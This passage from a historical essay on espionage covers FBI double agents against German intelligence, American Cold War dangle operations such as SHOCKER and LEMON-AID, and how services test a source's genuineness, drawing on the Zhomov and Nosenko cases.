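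Prosecution also had benefits that a secret operation could not provide. Hans Thomsen, the German chargé d'affaires in Washington, had known nothing about the spying and complained to Berlin that Germany might lose its last sympathisers in America over it. Ritter's intelligence career ended, and he moved to an air-defence post. Batvinis, a retired FBI agent, concludes that the case crippled German espionage in the United States. The Abwehr sent more agents, but several promptly offered to work for the FBI too.

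The publicity created a risk for Britain, because MI5's double agent TATE also reported to Hamburg. Once the Germans knew that one of their radios in America had been false for more than a year, they had good reason to test the ones in Britain, but they trusted TATE until the end of the war.

### Popov and the Pearl Harbor questions

Dušan Popov, MI5's TRICYCLE, arrived in New York in August 1941, between the arrests and the trial. The Germans had sent him to build a large new spy network, which the Allies could have run as a second Double Cross system if the FBI had been willing. The FBI insisted on controlling him while he was in the country, and the British reluctantly agreed. But the FBI wanted him to help catch German spies, according to *Into the Lion's Mouth*, Foy's review of a Popov biography in the CIA's journal.

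To trap spies, Popov only had to wait for the Germans to put their people in touch with him, as they had with Sebold. But to deceive the Germans for years, as MI5's agents did, he needed the FBI to avoid arrests that would make them suspicious. His relations with the FBI worsened, and the British recalled him to London, where he went back to deceiving the Germans.

Popov had also brought a German questionnaire, hidden in microdots, which are photographs reduced to the size of a full stop. About a third of its three pages concerned Hawaii, especially the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, which Japan attacked on 7 December. Loftis, in *FBI Skullduggery*, lists some of the questions: how deep the water was, where the munitions were stored and what torpedo nets protected the ships.

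Popov later wrote that he had brought information that could have prevented the attack on Pearl Harbor, and he blamed American red tape. Masterman, who was more measured, argued in a passage quoted by the novelist Graham Greene in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books that the questions clearly showed Pearl Harbor would be the first target if the United States went to war. He added that the British, who knew Popov better, should have stressed this to the Americans.

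The questionnaire was evidence of interest in Pearl Harbor, but it gave no date and did not mention an attack. Any enemy would want to know about the main base of the American Pacific fleet, and most of the questions were about other subjects. The questions about water depth and torpedo nets were more suggestive of an attack. British aircraft had torpedoed Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto in November 1940, and the Japanese had taken a close interest in their methods. An analyst who connected these facts could have justified a warning to review the harbour's defences. Masterman made his much firmer deduction in 1945, when he knew what had happened.

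What the FBI did with the questions is also disputed. Loftis, who also wrote the biography that Foy reviewed, says the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had the full text by 19 August. Hoover then sent President Roosevelt the microdots about aircraft production and pilot training but left out the ones about Hawaii. Foy writes that no warning reached the armed forces, and that none of eight official investigations of the attack mentioned Popov. That omission does not settle the matter, because the Double Cross system was still secret at the time. Foy also cautions that Loftis, like most biographers, is enamoured of his subject. If Hoover did keep the Hawaiian questions from the army and navy, it was a serious failure, but it is much harder to show that passing them on would have prevented the attack.

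### The FBI's wartime radio doubles

After the United States entered the war, the FBI began to work more like MI5. Jorge Mosquera, an Argentine businessman, had agreed to spy for the Germans because they would not let him take his money home. He reported this to the American consulate in Montevideo, and the FBI gave him the codename ND98. In February 1942, the month after the Duquesne sentences, his radio on Long Island made contact with Germany. The Abwehr accepted another secret transmitter near New York even though the trial had just shown that the FBI could use one against it.

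The FBI then invented sources for ND98. Batvinis (2019), in *D Day*, describes a War Department clerk, a Navy official who knew about ship movements, a Brooklyn Navy Yard worker and an aircraft company employee. All of them supposedly betrayed their country for cash, so ND98 kept asking the Germans for more, and they sent him nearly $47,000 in two years.

Another double agent, PEASANT, never reached America. He was Helmut Goldschmidt, a Dutch Jew whom the Abwehr had forced to spy by threatening his family. The FBI's representative in London thought he was a con man, so the British kept him there while FBI radio operators in Maryland pretended to be him. They told the Abwehr in Hamburg that he had found a job with Shell in Washington, and in his name they reported on America's enormous output of aviation fuel.

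Not every case was worth the money. Dieudonné Costes, a famous French aviator, expected the FBI to pay for a flat beside the Waldorf-Astoria and an accompanist for his wife, an aspiring singer. In 1943 Hoover called him a "lemon" and ordered his deportation, but the FBI was still using him when the war ended, according to Francis MacDonnell's 2015 book review in *Michigan War Studies Review*.

For the Normandy deception, planners in London wrote messages and sent them through the War Department to the FBI. KOHLER, a third radio double, said he had met soldiers in New York bars wearing a shoulder patch he didn't recognise. The patch belonged to the fictitious 55th Division, which was supposedly going to help invade Norway. His reports supported those of two British double agents in Iceland, who described American troops about to leave for Scotland. On 12 June 1944, six days after the landings,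 ND98 warned of further attacks on Norway, the Balkans and the Mediterranean.

The FBI's *ND-98* (2004) credits that agent with drawing German defences away from the places the Allies attacked. This probably overstates the effect of one radio, since the Germans were hearing similar stories from MI5's agents and from false radio traffic in Britain. The American reports were useful mainly because they seemed to come from independent witnesses across the Atlantic. The best evidence that the Germans believed any of the three comes from PEASANT's case. By January 1945, Allied codebreakers had found that the Germans were passing his reports to Japan as genuine and that the Japanese believed them too.

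## What did American dangles achieve against Soviet intelligence?

Most of the FBI's wartime double agents came to it after Germany had recruited them. During the Cold War, the FBI and the armed forces started more cases themselves, using dangles. They chose loyal Americans, gave them something to sell and sent them to Soviet intelligence or its allies.

### The producer who changed sides

Boris Morros, a Hollywood film and music producer, spent years as a genuine Soviet agent before becoming a double agent, an older pattern than the dangle. In *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*, Camp (2019) describes how a Russian official asked Morros for cover as a Paramount talent scout in Germany, and offered in return to see that food parcels reached Morros's family in the Soviet Union on time. The official was really Vasily Zubilin, who ran Soviet intelligence operations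 in the United States.

Morros later said the Soviets kept him working by threatening his family. But he had also gone bankrupt twice, and spying brought him an investor, Alfred Stern, a millionaire whom he later accused of spying too. Stern put $130,000 into a business in which Morros had invested only $6,000.

More than ten years passed before Morros went to the FBI. By then he knew a lot, because his handler, Jack Soble, had broken the rule against introducing members of a spy ring to each other. Soble and his wife had shared a villa with two of his agents, George and Jane Zlatovski. In 1957 the FBI arrested the Sobles and a third suspect, and Time reported a rumour that the third was "telling all". Prosecutors later indicted Stern and his wife, as well as the Zlatovskis. The indictment in *Scope of Soviet Activity in the United States* accused the Zlatovskis of conspiring with Soble since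 1940.

Morros was a difficult witness who gave different dates for his first contact with the Soviets and insisted that he had never told them anything useful. A dangle has no such past to hide but has to earn the trust that the Soviets already had in Morros.

### How to build a dangle

The Naval Investigative Service (2019), which handled counterintelligence for the US Navy, described three of its dangles in a booklet written around 1989. Its agents began with what the other side wanted to know. In 1980 one agent, Ron Olive, was investigating fraud at a naval electronics centre in Charleston, South Carolina, when he noticed that the staff worked on submarine communications. He thought the Soviets would be very interested in one of these employees, but later aimed the dangle at East Germany's Stasi instead.

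Investigators interviewed several employees on the pretext of a security survey and picked Bill Tanner, a calm civilian engineer. A few weeks later they invited him to a restaurant and asked whether he would join a sensitive operation, without telling him what the job was. They gave him about a week to decide. He agreed and began training.

A dangle also needs a believable reason to betray their country. Lieutenant Commander Art Lindberg, another naval dangle, had a modest income and was about to retire. Lieutenant Donna Geiger worked at an isolated naval station in Newfoundland and posed as a woman fed up with a male-dominated service. Both faked their willingness to spy, but Lindberg's career and Geiger's posting were real, and Soviet officers could have confirmed that by checking.

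The agent then has to meet the right people. Tanner walked into the East German embassy in Washington in December 1981 and offered classified information for money. In December 1986, Geiger boarded a Soviet research ship in the harbour at St John's, Newfoundland, with classified material to show she was serious, and left the captain a post-office box number.

After that, the controlling service has to wait. Geiger received the first letter in February 1987, but the Soviets then postponed the meeting they had promised in it. She met their agent on 17 May, five and a half months after her visit to the ship. They presumably used some of that time to check her story. She could not hurry them without appearing to be under orders to make the case succeed.

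The agent spent only a few hours with the other side at each meeting, but each one took extensive preparation. Tanner's case officer had to get him ready to lie to a trained intelligence officer. When the case officer told him he could still refuse to go to a meeting in East Berlin, Tanner replied, "Whatever it takes." The Americans could do little to protect him there.

### A sergeant plays volleyball

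The best-known American dangle, Operation SHOCKER, lasted more than twenty years. In 1959 the FBI, with the Army's permission, approached First Sergeant Joseph Cassidy, who worked in the Army's nuclear power office near Washington and had no intelligence training.

Cassidy got to know a Soviet naval attaché, whom the FBI suspected of spying, through a YMCA volleyball game, according to Kirkus Reviews' review of *Cassidy's Run*, a history of the operation by the journalist David Wise. The game gave the two men an ordinary reason to talk. Cassidy was soon selling information to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He and his handlers exchanged material through hidden drops, and Publishers Weekly's review of the book mentions messages on microdots inside hollow artificial rocks.

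At first Cassidy passed information about the nuclear power plant at Fort Belvoir. He then moved to Edgewood, the Army's centre for nerve-gas research, and later supplied documents from a military command. His handlers' questions went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed forces). A secret Pentagon committee reviewed every item, true or false, before he delivered it.

The operation was meant to identify Soviet spies, show how they worked in the United States and keep them too busy to recruit real agents. The GRU was most interested in nerve gas, which gave the Americans a chance to mislead Soviet scientists as well.

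Cassidy established himself by handing over genuine data. By 1964 the Americans thought the GRU trusted him enough to believe a large lie about a nerve agent called GJ. American chemists had been unable to make GJ stable enough for a weapon, but Cassidy's documents suggested that they had succeeded. The Americans hoped Soviet chemists would waste years trying to do the same. Cassidy eventually supplied more than 4,000 documents about GJ, which mixed real research with invented experiments.

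A false formula is clever feed material because the enemy has to do expensive laboratory work to find out that it is wrong. Even sceptical chemists might feel obliged to try it. But the plan assumed that they would fail where the Americans had failed and discover nothing useful in the process.

### Ten spies and two deaths

Penguin Random House, the publisher of David Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), credits the Cassidy operation with luring ten Soviet spies. They included a professor at the University of Minnesota, his wife, and a "sleeper" agent who lived quietly in the Bronx, waiting for a signal that nuclear war was coming. These discoveries are the strongest argument for the operation, because watching the Soviet embassy would probably not have led the FBI to a professor in Minnesota. The GRU also paid Cassidy hundreds of thousands of dollars.

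Two FBI agents died while following one of the spies. On 25 August 1977, Trenwith Basford, 60, an agent for over 35 years, was flying his own plane on surveillance in northern Minnesota with Mark Kirkland, 33. The plane crashed into Dewey Lake, according to the Society of Former Special Agents of the FBI's *Mark A. Kirkland*. To protect the operation, officials misled the press about the crash and for years did not tell the agents' families why the men had been flying there.

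For much of this time the FBI had little chance of putting the spies on trial. The Naval Investigative Service says the government brought no espionage prosecutions between 1966 and 1975. Officials preferred to find out what a spy had taken, and they feared that a public trial would reveal more secrets. This policy suited a long deception, because nobody had to choose between convicting the spies and keeping Cassidy in place.

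### Did SHOCKER help to create Novichok?

The Soviet Union later developed Novichok, a family of extremely powerful nerve agents. Wise suggests that the false research may have encouraged this work, and his publisher says the operation "could have spurred" it. Lobster's *Cold War Stories* summarises a stronger claim, that the deception backfired by driving the Soviets to develop deadlier chemical and biological weapons.

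Wise's theory that Cassidy's documents helped to bring about Novichok is plausible but unproven. Wise interviewed Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet nerve-gas programme for three decades and was arrested in 1992 for revealing Novichok's existence. Mirzayanov could confirm that the weapon was real, but proving Cassidy's role would require evidence that his documents reached the chemists and changed their work. The order of events is consistent with the theory, but the GRU was asking about nerve gas before it received the false research, so Soviet interest did not begin with the deception.

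There is better evidence about a related deception over biological weapons, though it suggests that the deception may have backfired. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the FBI and the Army then used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme, which soon violated a treaty banning such weapons.

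In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The title refers to Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general who secretly worked for the United States and passed on some of the false information.

Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it did not affect the decision to expand the Soviet germ warfare programme. That programme dated back to 1928, and Soviet intelligence never found the secret American one it had been told about. Leitenberg also notes that Soviet leadership papers never mention the deception, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. An earlier book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested that American deception may have contributed to the expansion, according to Bangor Daily News'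 *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

The approval system had a gap. A committee that clears feed material mainly checks whether a document gives away a secret, but someone also needs to consider what the enemy will do if it believes the lie. A government that thinks its rival has a new weapon may build one too instead of giving up.

### A cruise and a can of pears

Operation LEMON-AID was much shorter than SHOCKER and had a simpler aim. The FBI suspected that Soviet officials at the United Nations were spying on naval operations in New York and New Jersey. It also suspected the Soviets of using cruise ships to find recruits, according to SOFREP's *This is how the FBI captured 3 KGB agents in 1978*. Naval investigators approached Lindberg in April 1977, and that August he sailed on the Soviet cruise ship *Kazakhstan*. When the ship returned to New York, he gave one of its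 officers a note offering to sell information.

A Soviet officer telephoned him before the end of the month. After that, the two sides mostly used dead drops, places where one person leaves something for another to collect. The FBI's *Orange Juice Cartons and Rubber Hoses* (2006) says most of the drops were along the New Jersey Turnpike. The Soviets hid instructions and money in soda cans, cigarette packets, orange juice cartons and once a rubber hose from an appliance. They also left magnetic key holders in telephone booths. In October a letter addressed to "Ed" told him, in awkward English, that they had a lot of work to do that day, starting with his material and their first payment.

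The FBI and the naval investigators watched the dead drops and worked out who was emptying them. Dead drops normally protect an intelligence officer because the agent never has to see who collects the material, but a double agent tells the controlling service where and when to watch.

Lindberg supplied only declassified information until the last delivery. On 20 May 1978 the FBI gave him five canisters of classified material so that it could catch the buyers with real secrets. Two FBI agents hid in the boot of his car. He stopped on a back road, picked up a can labelled as pears, left the canisters and drove away. Other agents then arrested three Soviet officials.

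Vladimir Zinyakin had diplomatic immunity, so the United States expelled him. Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev had none, and a court convicted both of espionage. According to RJCF, a charity that honoured Lindberg, the government later exchanged them at Kennedy Airport for five Soviet dissidents, including Eduard Kuznetsov and Mark Dymshits.

In nine months, the FBI used Lindberg to identify three officers and gather enough evidence for a trial, and it gave away almost no real secrets. Unlike in SHOCKER, the FBI was not trying to convince the KGB that a false weapon was real, so it did not need the KGB to trust Lindberg for years.

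### What the Navy learned

Tanner's case, Operation SHOWDOWN, ran for nearly two years. He met East German agents a dozen times, including seven times in Mexico City, and received more than $21,000 for what they thought was sensitive information about submarine communications and an anti-submarine system. His main contact, Alfred Zehe, was a physicist from Dresden who could judge technical documents and ask good questions about them, so the Americans could not simply invent the feed material.

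In November 1983 Zehe came to Boston for a conference on vacuum physics. Tanner confronted him in a hotel lobby, and the FBI arrested him when he tried to leave. Zehe pleaded guilty, and his conviction was a legal landmark because all of his spying had taken place outside the United States. In June 1985 the United States exchanged him and three others in Berlin for 23 prisoners from East German and Polish jails.

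Geiger's case, Operation STATION ZEBRA, shows more clearly what a double agent can learn from the sponsor's questions. At her second meeting, a man who called himself Michael asked about SOSUS, the American network of underwater listening equipment, and about the area her station covered. In December 1987 he asked what the Americans knew about the sounds Soviet submarines made and how they tracked the submarines. The Navy learned from these questions which of its advantages worried the Soviets, and the questions suggested that the Soviets did not yet have good answers.

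Michael also gave her a camera modified for copying documents, materials for secret writing and an address in East Berlin where she could write to arrange meetings. The investigators could examine all of this and look for the same equipment or address in other cases.

He turned out to be Stephen Ratkai, the Canadian-born son of a Hungarian émigré. He had no diplomatic post to draw attention to him, and as a Canadian he could travel freely around North America. In June 1988 Geiger led him to a hotel room full of hidden recording equipment, and Canadian authorities arrested him as he left. He pleaded guilty and received two concurrent nine-year sentences. The Navy also took the case as confirmation that Soviet ships visiting St John's were gathering intelligence.

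### Were the dangles worth it?

The best-documented gain is the exposure of people the Americans might not otherwise have found. Zehe, Ratkai and the professor in Minnesota all worked outside the embassies that counterintelligence officers usually watch. The KGB could replace an expelled officer within months, but would have had much more trouble replacing a physicist or a Canadian citizen willing to spy. The cases also led to swaps that freed people from prison, although the Americans could not have known this at the start.

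It is harder to show that dangles kept Soviet officers from recruiting real spies. Lindberg may have taken up some officers' time, but while the KGB was emptying his drops, it was also receiving genuine naval secrets from John Walker's ring, its most valuable naval source. One member, Jerry Whitworth, gave Walker 25 to 50 rolls of film at a time, two to four times a year.

Exposing dangles did not stop Soviet intelligence from accepting volunteers. *Reader's Digest* published Lindberg's story in 1980. Six years later Geiger made a very similar offer on another Soviet ship, and the Soviets accepted her too. They may have turned away others. In 1984 Robert Cordrey, a Marine instructor who wanted to sell documents about nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, repeatedly telephoned foreign embassies without success before a Czechoslovak officer agreed to meet him. The embassies may have suspected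 a provocation, or they may just have thought he had little worth buying, since all the documents he offered were unclassified.

Their experience running dangles did not make the Americans good at recognising them. In 1987, the year Geiger first met Ratkai, the CIA accepted Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB dangle whom Orleans describes as an important channel for Soviet disinformation.

Time says that the CIA was so generous with real secrets that many KGB officers won big promotions. Like the Abwehr officers whom MI5 deceived, these officers then had a reason to defend their agents, but the United States gave up true information in the process.

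The agents took risks, and longer cases left more time for something to go wrong. Nicholas Shadrin, a Soviet naval officer who had defected to the United States in 1959, disappeared in Vienna while working as an American double agent. Time's *In trying to fool the KGB, the U.S. may have fooled itself* reported that officials did not know whether the KGB had trapped him or someone on his own side had betrayed him. A service could also lose an agent's loyalty, as the FBI came to fear it had with Katrina Leung, its prized source on China.

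No public audit compares what the Americans gained from their dangles with what they gave away. The Naval Investigative Service described SHOWDOWN as one of the few double-agent operations to become public, and all three cases in its booklet ended in arrests. Operations that the Soviets saw through, or that gave away valuable secrets and produced nothing, were much less likely to be included. Even SHOCKER, the subject of a book, is difficult to judge. The FBI can count the spies who met Cassidy, but the value of 4,000 documents about GJ depends on what Soviet chemists did with them.

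## How does a service test whether a source is genuine?

No single test can prove that a source is genuine, because an adversary can prepare a controlled agent for any test it expects. Services therefore combine several tests and repeat them throughout a case. This work, called asset validation, checks whether the source is free of enemy control, has the access they claim and reports truthfully. A test is useful only if it is harder for a controlled agent to pass than for a genuine source.

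### Checking the person

An officer first establishes who the source is by examining their documents, asking about their job and looking up names in the files. Begoum accepts that no service can trace every name an agent mentions, but wants thorough checks on anyone with family, emotional or business ties to the agent. These checks catch impostors and some fabricators, but rarely a good dangle, whose record may be entirely true, as the naval officer Art Lindberg's was.

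According to Begoum, the best clue to how an agent will behave is which service they worked for first, for how long, how closely and whether by choice. Orleans writes that KGB officers who worked abroad distrusted volunteers who immediately offered to spy and arrived with a complete plan for staying in touch. But a genuine volunteer from a security service knows how spies get caught and so has good reason to plan ahead, and a controlling service can tell its agent to hesitate.

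The officer judges motive by comparing the reasons a source gives with what their story and behaviour suggest. In Begoum's example, someone who professes a love of democracy ought to show some sign of it. A controlled agent can use a real grievance or invent one that is hard to check, such as an unhappy marriage. Genuine spies often have muddled motives, so an unconvincing explanation is only weak evidence against a source.

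Surveillance, telephone taps and opened mail may reveal that the source is secretly meeting another service. A controlled agent can avoid detection by reporting through a hidden channel instead of in person. The testing service must also work somewhere it can follow people, which rules out the enemy's capital.

A polygraph records bodily reactions, such as changes in breathing and pulse, while a person answers questions. Begoum recommends using it early and repeating the test later. But it cannot detect a lie directly. Fear may make a genuine spy react strongly, while a practised deceiver may hardly react at all. The test seems least likely to catch willing double agents, who tend to stay calm under pressure. In 1976 an internal CIA study called the agency's methods of detecting deception, which relied mainly on the polygraph, "clearly obsolete" and recommended developing new ones.

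### Checking what the source delivers

Corroboration means comparing a source's reports with those of other sources. The 1976 study describes it as the one basic principle that CIA officers, new and experienced, had long depended on. It works only if the sources are independent. In 1986 an anonymous writer, whom the CIA called Mister X, sent six letters to one of its officers in Bonn. He claimed to work for the KGB and said it had caught a CIA agent through a technical penetration of the agency's Moscow station. The CIA later concluded that the KGB had invented him. If a KGB dangle had told the same story, the two reports would have agreed only because the KGB was behind both.

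Information that hurts the other side is better evidence that a source is genuine than harmless information, although a service controlling the source may give away secrets that are about to lose their value. Judging the damage takes expertise, and some genuine sources don't know enough to reveal anything damaging.

A service can also ask a source a question it already knows the answer to. It might ask which officer has just taken over a department, after learning the name elsewhere. A wrong answer is suspicious, although an honest source may be mistaken. But a controlled source may also answer correctly, because the controlling service will probably let its agent give the right name if it is harmless. The most revealing questions are about things the other side badly wants to hide, but asking them may show the other side how much the service already knows.

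A source inside the opposing service can establish whether an agent is genuine by seeing the agent's file. However, services tell very few people about a double agent, so an insider's ignorance of such an operation is only weak evidence that the agent is genuine. The opposing service may also be controlling the insider.

The enemy can use an insider in the same way. When Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985, he told it which of its dangles the CIA had recognised. He reasoned that the KGB would not punish agents it already controlled. This let the KGB study its failures, and Ames later coached his handlers on making their dangles more convincing.

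### Sources who cannot be met freely

Intelligence officers call a country a "denied area" if its security service is strong enough to prevent normal meetings with agents. Paul Redmond, a former head of CIA counterintelligence, identified four ways to test a source there:

- a penetration of the opposing service;
- the value of the intelligence the source provides;
- confirmation of that intelligence by other sources;
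- the circumstances of the case, especially how it began.

Orleans gives a longer list of traditional methods that also includes polygraphs, surveillance, operational tests and gathering information about the source. These are difficult or impossible when a street meeting can last only a few minutes. Most of the remaining methods can be manipulated. If the source is a dangle, the controlling service chooses the intelligence, stages the beginning of the case and may also run the sources that confirm the reports. Of the four remaining methods, the controlling service is unable to arrange only a genuine penetration.

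### A volunteer on the night train

The KGB dangle Aleksandr Zhomov exploited all these difficulties from 1987 to 1990. The main documents on his case remain secret, so Orleans reconstructed it from memoirs and other public sources, which sometimes conflict.

The CIA was desperate to know why the KGB had arrested so many of its Soviet agents in 1985 and 1986. Ames had betrayed them, and the KGB wanted to keep the CIA from looking for a traitor. Zhomov belonged to the KGB directorate that handled counterintelligence inside the Soviet Union. He had served for ten years, spoke excellent English and supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow.

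One night in May 1987, Zhomov approached Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief, in the last carriage of the Red Arrow, the overnight train from Moscow to Leningrad. He handed over recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long note that accurately described Zhomov's job but did not give his name. He said that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing, and that he wanted to earn a new life in America by spying for the CIA. The CIA codenamed him GTPROLOGUE.

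The note also told Downing to park at one of several restaurants or cinemas every Friday evening and leave his car unlocked with his briefcase inside. Zhomov would get in, supposedly to search the briefcase for diplomatic mail, and leave documents there. Downing would put any message for him in a specially marked envelope. They could also pass things on the train.

These arrangements made sense for a man whose job was to watch Downing, but they also prevented any real questioning. Zhomov could refuse a longer meeting because his own surveillance teams would notice his absence, and his job gave him no reason to travel abroad. Downing went out every Friday, but Zhomov made contact only about once a month, on a date Downing could not predict.

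### True reports and a false explanation

In June 1987 Zhomov warned the CIA that the KGB was about to send its Moscow station a series of dangles, which would leave the station no time for real volunteers. Over four months starting in July, people matching his descriptions approached the CIA.

This was valuable information from someone who could plausibly have known it, but the KGB gave up only some dangles it had created for the purpose. CIA managers helped the plan succeed. They feared that turning the dangles away would make the KGB suspect Zhomov, so they told the station to run them. Running them took up most of the station's officers and time, although everyone involved knew that the dangles would produce nothing reliable.

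Also in June, Zhomov delivered a complete and accurate list of the CIA sources whom the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, and what had happened to them. The KGB revealed little by confirming arrests it had already made. The list came with the false explanation that brilliant KGB surveillance and careless CIA work had exposed every agent. This was easy to believe because some CIA officers in Moscow already feared that the KGB had surveillance they could not detect.

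Zhomov also benefited from a CIA belief that the KGB never used its own staff officers as dangles. In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, studied sources and volunteers whom the agency had rejected as provocations, and concluded that most had probably been genuine. The KGB had not risked a staff officer as a dangle in any of the cases he examined. Gerber never presented this as a guarantee, but it became a rule of thumb in the CIA's Soviet division. FBI agents held the same view.

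The evidence for the rule that the KGB would not use a staff officer as a dangle was weaker than it seemed. Even if the KGB had used staff officers for one dangle in seven, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that a sample of twenty dangles included no staff officers. A study of past cases might also have counted a successful staff-officer dangle as genuine. Once Ames was working for the KGB, it could probably learn from him what the CIA believed and do the opposite.

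Gerber, who by then headed the division, did not fully trust the rule. He and his deputy, Redmond, suspected Zhomov from the start but decided to run him anyway. He would be extremely valuable if he was genuine, and even if he was not, his lies would show what the KGB wanted the CIA to believe. Running him was reasonable as long as the CIA kept testing him and limited what it risked.

### The exit he did not take

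Counterintelligence officers wrote questions to check whether Zhomov was genuine, but some managers resisted sending them because sharp questioning might "make him mad". Some questions did go out, and officers who were already wary found his answers vague or improbable. When pressed, he said he was saving his best information until the CIA got him out of the Soviet Union, yet he never asked when that would be. After his first reports, he provided nothing else that was certain to hurt the KGB.

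The CIA learned Zhomov's name only after Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the same KGB directorate, defected to the FBI in New Jersey in November 1989. Papushin recognised Zhomov in a photograph and said that he was happily married and devoted to his daughter. This weakened Zhomov's story, but Papushin did not know that Zhomov was a dangle, so he could not settle whether Zhomov was genuine.

By April 1990, the five people at headquarters with access to the case were voting informally after each exchange on whether Zhomov was genuine. A majority voted yes only about half the time.

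The CIA then arranged Zhomov's escape, partly as a test. He sent photographs for a false passport and later collected it from a dead drop in Moscow. He was to leave Russia on 10 July 1990, travel through Estonia and take a ferry to Helsinki. A genuine volunteer would have every reason to go, but if the KGB controlled him, it would have to let an officer who knew its Moscow surveillance leave the country or find an excuse for him to stay.

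Zhomov did not arrive. On 14 July, on the Red Arrow train, a man who may have been Zhomov slipped an angry note to the wife of Michael Cline, the new station chief. The writer complained that the false identity was too dangerous to use and said he would lie low. A frightened but genuine spy might have written the same thing. But when the Clines reached Leningrad, they saw Zhomov openly working with the team following them. The CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled him all along.

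The KGB got a CIA passport and an escape route from the test. Zhomov had also harmed at least one honest volunteer, Sergey Fedorenko, a former academic who was not under KGB control. In 1989 some of Zhomov's reporting on dangles apparently persuaded the CIA to reject Fedorenko's information.

Orleans finds no evidence that the CIA ever considered Zhomov's explanation of its losses more likely than a traitor. The KGB may only have wanted to delay the search for one. The CIA began examining Ames as one of several suspects in November 1989 and focused on him in 1991, and he was arrested in 1994, but nobody can say how much of that time was due to Zhomov.

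### Which warning signs meant something?

Orleans identifies several warning signs in the case but cautions that some also appear with genuine sources.

| Warning sign | What Zhomov did | Could a genuine source do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited production | Claimed little access to secrets his job should have given him | Yes, to protect himself or to keep something to bargain with |
| Poor answers to tests | Gave vague replies or postponed them | Yes, if he did not know or could not write safely |
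| Control of contact | Decided how and when to communicate | Yes, especially in Moscow |
| Perfect timing | Offered exactly what the CIA wanted to know | Yes, by coincidence |
| Weak motive | Described a failing marriage that a colleague thought was happy | Yes, since people hide such problems at work |
| No hurry to leave | Never asked for a date, though he said he wanted to escape | Possibly, but it contradicts his stated reason for spying |
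| Enemy mistakes | Praised the KGB's skill while it clumsily exposed two dangles he had predicted | Yes, but the mistake contradicts his report |

The danger of working in Moscow could have explained the limited production, the poor answers and the control of contact, so these were not three separate pieces of evidence against him. It did not explain the two exposed dangles, or why a man who wanted to leave never asked when he could go. CIA officers apparently put the exposed dangles down to the KGB's usual carelessness, without noticing that this contradicted Zhomov's account of the KGB's brilliance.

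Orleans thinks some officers may have wanted a great success badly enough to tolerate these doubts. Like the KGB, the Cubans and East Germans benefited from this weakness when they deceived the CIA in the 1980s. In 1987 the agency began developing a formal review process, the Agent Validation System, which its operations directorate adopted in 1991.

### Yuri Nosenko and the fear of volunteers

A generation earlier, the CIA had made the opposite mistake. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer temporarily in Geneva, contacted an American diplomat on 5 June 1962 and defected in Switzerland in 1964. According to *Yuri Nosenko*, his obituary in The Independent, he had been one of the KGB case officers for Lee Harvey Oswald, the former US marine who went to the Soviet Union in 1959 and later killed President Kennedy. If Nosenko was lying, he might have been hiding a Soviet role in the murder.

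James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, believed that Nosenko was part of an enormous KGB deception. So did David Murphy, who headed the Soviet division, and his subordinate Tennent Bagley. Their critics in the agency called this theory the "Monster Plot".

The CIA confined Nosenko for about three years. The CIA's *Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* describes the conditions as strict and relatively austere. The agency gave him more freedom from 1967 and released him completely in 1969. He became an American citizen in 1974 and worked for the agency as a consultant.

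Nosenko's accusers applied several of the standard tests badly. A memo of March 1964 dismissed his intelligence production as "practically nil" and said this alone cast doubt on him. A later CIA memo called that judgement incorrect and noted that nobody had consulted the three officers with the background to make it. According to The Washington Times (2007), Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who later reviewed the whole file, credited Nosenko with identifying or providing leads to some 238 Americans.

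The CIA's Soviet division even counted corroboration against Nosenko. He suggested that the CIA try to recruit two of his friends, Soviet officials working in New York and Paris. Other sources had already reported that the two might be willing, and the division took this agreement as a sign that the KGB was offering them as bait. If agreement and disagreement are both treated as signs of deception, no other source can ever clear the suspect. According to the 1976 CIA study, there were by definition no longer any valid independent sources.

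Bagley called his method "mirror reading". Begoum had used the same phrase for imagining an operation from the enemy's point of view, but warned officers not to assume that the enemy thinks as they do. The 1976 study found no definition of Bagley's version in thousands of pages of his division's work, and suggests, as a guess, that it began as taking a defector's statements to mean the opposite. The study also found that the CIA had no written criteria for judging whether a defector was genuine. Anatoliy Golitsyn, an earlier defector whom Angleton trusted, had never taken a psychological test.

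Secrecy made these mistakes harder to correct. The CIA's *Counterintelligence in the Case of Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* (1976) describes how Angleton's staff shared its conclusions freely but mostly without supporting evidence. While the Soviet officer Oleg Penkovsky was supplying a great deal of important strategic information, Angleton told people outside the CIA that Penkovsky was a Soviet provocation.

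The CIA's *Conclusions and Comments in the Case of Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* found in October 1968 that he was who he said he was and had held the KGB posts he claimed. The 1976 study went further, concluding that he had been genuine from the beginning. Bagley never agreed, and he defended his theory in a 2007 book. The later findings are more convincing because the case against Nosenko depended on a method that could hardly have cleared anyone.

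One argument in the 1976 study was weak, however. The study rated such a plot very unlikely, partly because there was no known case of the Soviet Union using an acknowledged Soviet citizen to infiltrate a major non-Communist government. The Soviet division was making a similar argument about staff officers when Zhomov appeared. The cases differed because Zhomov stayed in Moscow under KGB supervision while Nosenko put himself in American hands, but both arguments relied on the assumption that the enemy's past habits limited what it might do next.

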